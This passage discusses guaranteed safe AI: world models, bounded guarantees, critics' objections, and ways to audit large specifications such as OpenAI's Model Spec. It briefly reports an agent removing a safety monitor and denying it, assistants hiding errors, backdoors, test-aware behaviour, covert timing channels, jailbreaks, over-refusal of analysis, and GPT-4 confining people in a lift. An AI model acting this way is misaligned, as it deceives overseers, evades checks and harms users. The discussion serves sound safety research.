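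People who build world models face a similar choice between accuracy and legibility, especially when the models include humans. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may sometimes be a fundamental trade-off between the two. A highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence. As with other unknowns, they propose modelling only the range of things that people might do.

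In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose an AI controller at a pumping station develops a dangerous fault on 1% of days, and a human operator then has to shut it down. If the operator fails to do so with probability h, the daily risk of harm is 0.01 × h. The verifier has to use the highest h that the model allows.

| What the model allows | Failure rate h | Guaranteed limit on daily risk |
|---|---|---|
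| One exact figure | 10% | 0.1% |
| A narrow range | 5% to 20% | 0.2% |
| A wide range | 0% to 50% | 0.5% |
| Any behaviour at all | 0% to 100% | 1% |

If society accepts a daily risk of 0.3%, the same station passes under the first two models and fails under the other two. But if the operator is overworked and actually fails 40% of the time, the true risk is 0.4%, so the first two guarantees are false and the last two are true. A wider set of possible operator behaviors can never give a stronger guarantee, but it is more likely to include what people actually do. The last row assumes no help from the operator, so the controller has to be safe enough on its own.

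An auditor would also need to ask whether the range holds for the operator's failure rate when there is a fault, not for the average rate. An operator who responds to 90% of alarms on average may miss most of those that come during a storm at night, and storms may also cause the faults. Still, a plant manager can understand and dispute the claim that the operator fails at most 20% of the time, but could hardly do the same with a neural network that imitates the operator.

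A modeller can also allow for the chance that the model itself is wrong. Suppose experts judge that it is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee proved for n steps should then hold in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

If δ is one in 10,000 per hour, this is 99.8% for a day but 42% for a year. δ is also part of the trusted base, because no proof within the model can establish how often the model is wrong.

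### The dispute over world models and specifications

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think these problems defeat its main purpose. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. About half of these missions have failed, so perfect software might have reduced the failure rate to roughly 40%.

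In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that when a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, and that no model represents the world perfectly. But a model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. Such a model also doesn't need the complete data about starting conditions that Dickson considers unobtainable for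 most threats from AI.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't need such a prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but Ammann accepts that.

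This answer makes the world model far smaller by narrowing the specification from "does no harm" to "cannot enter human cells". But Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone used gene-editing tools to insert it directly into a cell's DNA. Auditors would still have to check whether the narrower specification covers every route that matters, which is the same problem of matching a specification to an intention.

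Dickson and Ammann disagree less about specifications than they seem to. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann also considers guaranteed safe AI unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. The approach is less suitable where much depends on what individual people do, and more suitable in areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. There, engineers can specify which states of one particular system are acceptable, without a general definition of harm. Or they can require only that the system stay in states from which a simpler backup controller could recover.

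Dickson also interprets supporters as promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objects that a safety specification may allow some probability of harm, as long as the guarantee limits it. This objection seems right, and ARIA's requirement has this form. But it doesn't answer Dickson's more basic point, because a guaranteed limit of 1% depends on the model as much as a limit of 0% does.

In a comment on Ammann's post, a critic who is evidently Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration. The critic adds that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if one really believed in the guarantee. This second objection is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can warn when one of them fails. The first is stronger, because a model that allows the operator at the pumping station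 to do anything is sound, but no guarantee proved from it can rely on the operator acting correctly.

Another commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Someone suggests assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, and then limiting how much the AI system may communicate. The same commenter concedes that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that an AI system could pass on extra information through the timing of its answers. The proposed model of a person is therefore short enough for anyone to read, but there is not yet a way to tell whether it is true.

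## Can a large specification be audited without compositional structure?

People might audit a large AI system without a compositional specification in at least four ways. They might keep the specification short, write it in plain language, rely on AI assistants to find its errors, or test the system instead. For example, a limit on how much the system may communicate fits on one line, though it may be the wrong limit. If every safety requirement were that short, nobody would need to divide specifications into parts. If any of the four approaches works for large systems without reintroducing composition in another form, the strong version of the claim that auditing requires compositional structure is false.

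### One short statement and a small checker

Having people read a theorem's statement but not its proof works best in a case like Fermat's Last Theorem, where the statement is one line however long the proof is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider level 9 enough for formal proofs. Only level 10 requires a proof that people can read.

But a short statement can depend on long definitions. Fermat's theorem uses whole numbers, addition and powers, which have short and familiar definitions. Compare this statement about a grid controller:

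In every model in the class, the probability that a hospital loses power this year is at most one in a million.

A short sentence about whether a hospital "loses power" depends on the whole world model for its meaning. The modeller presumably has to define "loses power" by the voltage at the hospital's connection, which depends on lines, generators, demand and weather.

No one seems to have published a count of the definitions behind a realistic safety statement. Suppose the statement uses three defined terms, each definition uses three more, and this continues for six layers. The auditor then has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 definitions to read, which takes 91 hours at five minutes each. An auditor with less time could stop at a term such as "the voltage at the hospital's connection" and rely on a short description of how the model calculates it. But that description is an interface,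 so the auditor would be relying on compositional structure.

Auditors could also check a definition by its consequences. They might ask an AI prover to show that a hospital with no supply for an hour counts as having lost power, and that one with normal voltage all year does not. This works even if the definition is a single block of a thousand lines, and it gets easier as AI gets better at proofs. However, the auditor has to think of revealing cases, and a definition that handles twenty cases correctly may still fail on the next.

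Another option is a statement that depends on very little of the world. For example, "the controller never opens a circuit breaker without a signed order from an operator" requires definitions of commands and signatures, but no model of the weather. It stays the same length however large the grid becomes. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications of this kind, which are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary for it, such as a requirement that the AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such requirements can make a system much less useful. They can also fail to cover everything that matters, as the circuit-breaker rule does if an operator signs an order that blacks out a hospital.

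People can therefore audit some guarantees about a large system without dividing anything into parts, as they can with the memory-safety theorem for the RISC-V library. But the method works by avoiding large specifications, so it doesn't refute the claim that auditing them requires compositional structure.

### Rules in plain language

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. People are its main audience, and legibility is one criterion for its success, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly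 address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

Plain language can cover matters that nobody knows how to formalise, such as when a joke is unkind or when advice is paternalistic. It also preserves distinctions between "may", "should" and "must" that formal languages tend to lose.

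The Model Spec does have some rules of combination, mainly the chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, says that a model should default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

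But these rules do not cover every conflict. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. For some grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations for the model to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". This may well be the best policy for a chatbot, but it means someone who understands each principle can't always work out what the principles together require.

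Even a strict order of priority does not help if the terms are vague. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank preventing harm to people above obeying them. GPT-4's input included a report that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety.

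Legal systems also rely on vague rules in natural language, and societies have managed with them for centuries. He et al. argue that law limits the resulting confusion through precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation, and that AI training has nothing comparable. As substitutes, they tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling AI judges how to interpret them. Both made a panel of AI judges significantly more consistent on 5,000 real requests to chatbots. Plain-language specifications can therefore improve without becoming formal, though a panel could agree on the wrong interpretation.

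### Testing principles against each other

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such problems come up. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. For example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. AI also wrote versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values.

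The researchers generated over 410,000 scenarios and selected a varied set of 300,000. Twelve models from four companies responded to these, and another AI model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models with one another. Three AI judges read the whole Model Spec and voted on whether each response complied with it. The judges found all five responses noncompliant in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. If five very different responses all violate the spec, there may be no response that complies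 with it. One request carried some risk but could have come from a genuine researcher. Answering it would violate safety rules, and refusing it would violate the principle "assume best intentions".

The judges often disagreed about what the Spec requires. Any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of responses. In the scenarios where models disagreed most, the judges faulted all five responses 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. In one scenario, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out such well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

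These figures concern models and a Model Spec from 2025, so they may not apply to the current version. The method can also miss conflicts. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, and the researchers sampled fewer than 3% of them. The values also form about six billion groups of three. And if all the models resolve a conflict in the same way, the method misses it, because it relies on disagreement between models.

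### Turning prose back into parts

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicts in the text itself, using a version of the Model Spec from before the October reorganisation. With the help of AI, they divided it into 405 rules in plain language. Each rule has an authority level, a precondition P that states when it applies, and a postcondition Q that states what the model must then do. This is close to the assumption and guarantee in a contract. Two rules at the same level are inconsistent if there is a situation s in which

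P₁(s) and P₂(s) both hold, but no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s).

One rule is that the model should not change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Another is that code meant for use should normally run without syntax errors. Suppose a user submits code with a syntax error and asks the model to add comments and return only the code. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it leaves the error in.

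The 405 rules form 81,810 pairs. Xie and colleagues compared only rules at the same level, because the chain of command determines which rule takes precedence when the levels differ. This left 27,589 pairs. At five minutes a pair, that would reduce the work from more than three working years to just over one. They then sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules and had an AI model examine each group. The model flagged 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

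This audit of prose succeeded, at about $11 per confirmed conflict. It is also evidence that structure helps, since the researchers had to recreate parts and used the chain of command to avoid two-thirds of the comparisons. But these parts are less independent than those of a compositional specification, because an exception or example elsewhere in the Model Spec can change what a rule requires. The researchers therefore had to attach the relevant passages to each rule. Without those passages, the AI would have reported conflicts that the document already resolves.

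The audit also relied on the assumption that the chain of command resolves each conflict in favor of the right instruction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has moved the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. This change doesn't create a contradiction, so an audit that looks only for contradictions would not flag it.

### Letting an AI assistant look for errors

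In that audit, people had to judge only 13 cases. ARIA wants its tools for finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions to give similar help with formal models. It also wants auditors to be able to see where a choice came from and how it changed. An auditor might then never read most of the specification, and instead watch a simulated week in which the grid controller obeys every rule but a hospital still loses power.

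The auditor doesn't have to trust the assistant that found this case, because a small program can confirm that the specification permits everything the controller did, and the auditor can see that the result is unacceptable. The specification's length makes little difference to the auditor. Of the four alternatives, this one probably weakens the necessity claim the most, because it works for large specifications and can find an error without interfaces.

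But it's much harder to know what to conclude when an assistant finds nothing. Random samples are not enough, because if one in 10,000 permitted runs ends in a blackout, 100 random runs have only about a 1% chance of including one. The assistant has to search for bad runs, and it may miss them. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a test in which two AI models had to find conflicts between rules for writing code. Of 11 conflicts constructed for the test, one model found nine and the other five. Both models missed a real conflict in all five attempts, perhaps because the two rules had no words in common.

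Suppose that 30% of specifications contain a serious conflict. If an assistant that finds nine out of 11 conflicts reports none, there is a 7% chance that the specification contains one. With an assistant that finds five out of 11, the chance is 19%. If the assistant deliberately hides conflicts, the chance remains 30%. A second assistant helps only if it finds conflicts that the first one misses, but both models missed the same real conflict.

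Assistants can also be unreliable in less expected ways. Xie and colleagues found that commercial AI models often refused to analyse the Model Spec in depth until the researchers replaced the names of the company and its models. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. ARIA does not want its approach to require blind trust in AI agents, but it says it is an open question how much the approach depends on the agents being aligned and reliable.

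One safeguard is to ask the assistant for a proof as well as a report. If S is the long specification, the assistant could propose a short statement T, such as "no hospital is without power for more than ten minutes", and prove that S implies T. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof. But the assistant could still choose a true statement that leaves out the most dangerous cases, and T would depend on definitions like any other short statement.

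Explaining an error usually does require a specification that is divided into parts. Suppose the auditor wants to know why the specification allows Thursday's blackout. If the specification consists of 40,000 inequalities over unnamed variables, the assistant might reply that lowering the limit in inequality 31,207 would prevent it. The auditor could test this change but would have little idea what else it would forbid. If the specification has a named contract for maintenance, the assistant could explain that this contract allows both of the hospital's supply lines to be off at once, and a grid engineer could judge whether that should ever happen.

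Provenance also has to be attached to specific parts of a specification. HASH, the company that leads ARIA's work on human-AI interaction, builds graphs in which each element has a type and a recorded origin. In the audit of the Model Spec, the AI had to name two rules, describe a situation where both apply, and show that nothing in their context resolves the conflict. These methods require a specification to be divided into parts, but they don't require full contracts or wiring diagrams.

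The assistant might also create the parts itself, by translating an undivided specification into a compositional one and proving that the two are equivalent. People would still need a compositional version to read, but nobody would have had to write the original that way. Most of the argument from limited attention would still hold, but the case for making engineers use compositional languages would be weaker. This approach would work only if a version with short interfaces exists, and attempts to divide real systems suggest we can't take that for granted.

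### Testing the system instead

People can test a system without a readable specification by watching what it does and judging whether the results are acceptable. They can also find errors this way that nobody could find by reading the specification. In the garage example, an engineer who charged both batteries for one evening would have noticed the heat that the contracts left out.

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare the failures are, not on how complicated the system is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little optimistic, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure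 rate is below 3/n. To show at that confidence that a car fails less than once in a billion miles, testers would need about three billion miles without a failure.

These calculations also assume the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. People may search for weaknesses that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A malicious developer could build in a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing what triggers it. An AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. In these cases, more tests of the same kind may add very little assurance.

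For these reasons, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't give the strong guarantees that advanced AI will require. They compare relying on tests to building bridges without much theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is suggestive, but better materials and inspections presumably helped too. People also need tests to find out whether a world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems to be the main advantage of a world model for an auditor, who can challenge a written assumption about other drivers more easily than one implicit in a million miles of driving data.

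Composition can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test a system. Suppose a car stops if either its camera or its laser sensor detects an obstacle, and engineers want to show that both sensors miss the same obstacle at most once in a million. Testing them together would take about three million trials without a failure. If the two sensors fail independently, engineers only need to show that each misses at most one obstacle in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials per sensor. But this reasoning fails if fog blinds both sensors, so somebody has to audit the assumption that they fail independently.

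Testers also use the parts of a specification to decide what to test. OpenAI published a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. Without a list of statements, testers would struggle to know what they had left out.

### How the methods compare

No published experiment seems to have compared these methods on the same large specification, so the table relies on the arguments and smaller studies above. The methods miss different errors, so there is good reason to combine them. For example, a test might reveal the missing heat in the garage, while a proof could cover a rare sequence of faults that no test included.

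| Method | What people read | What they trust unread | How effort grows | Which errors escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short statement with a checked proof | The statement and its definitions | The checker, and any definitions they skip | Hardly at all if the definitions are few and standard, but with the world model if they describe the world | Wrong definitions, and harms the statement doesn't mention |
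| Plain-language specification | Rules, examples and exceptions | The AI system's interpretation of the text | With the number of rules that can apply together | Conflicts in unforeseen situations, and different readings of the same words |
| AI-assisted audit | Selected cases and explanations | The thoroughness and honesty of the assistant's search | With the number of cases to judge, not directly with the specification's length | Errors that the assistant misses or hides |
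| Testing | Results of tests | The similarity between tests and real use | With the rarity of the failures | Rare failures, new conditions and behaviour that changes during tests |
| Compositional specification | Contracts, wiring diagrams and basic definitions | The checker and the modelling tools | Roughly with the number of parts, if interfaces stay short | Influences missing from the model, and mistakes in shared definitions |
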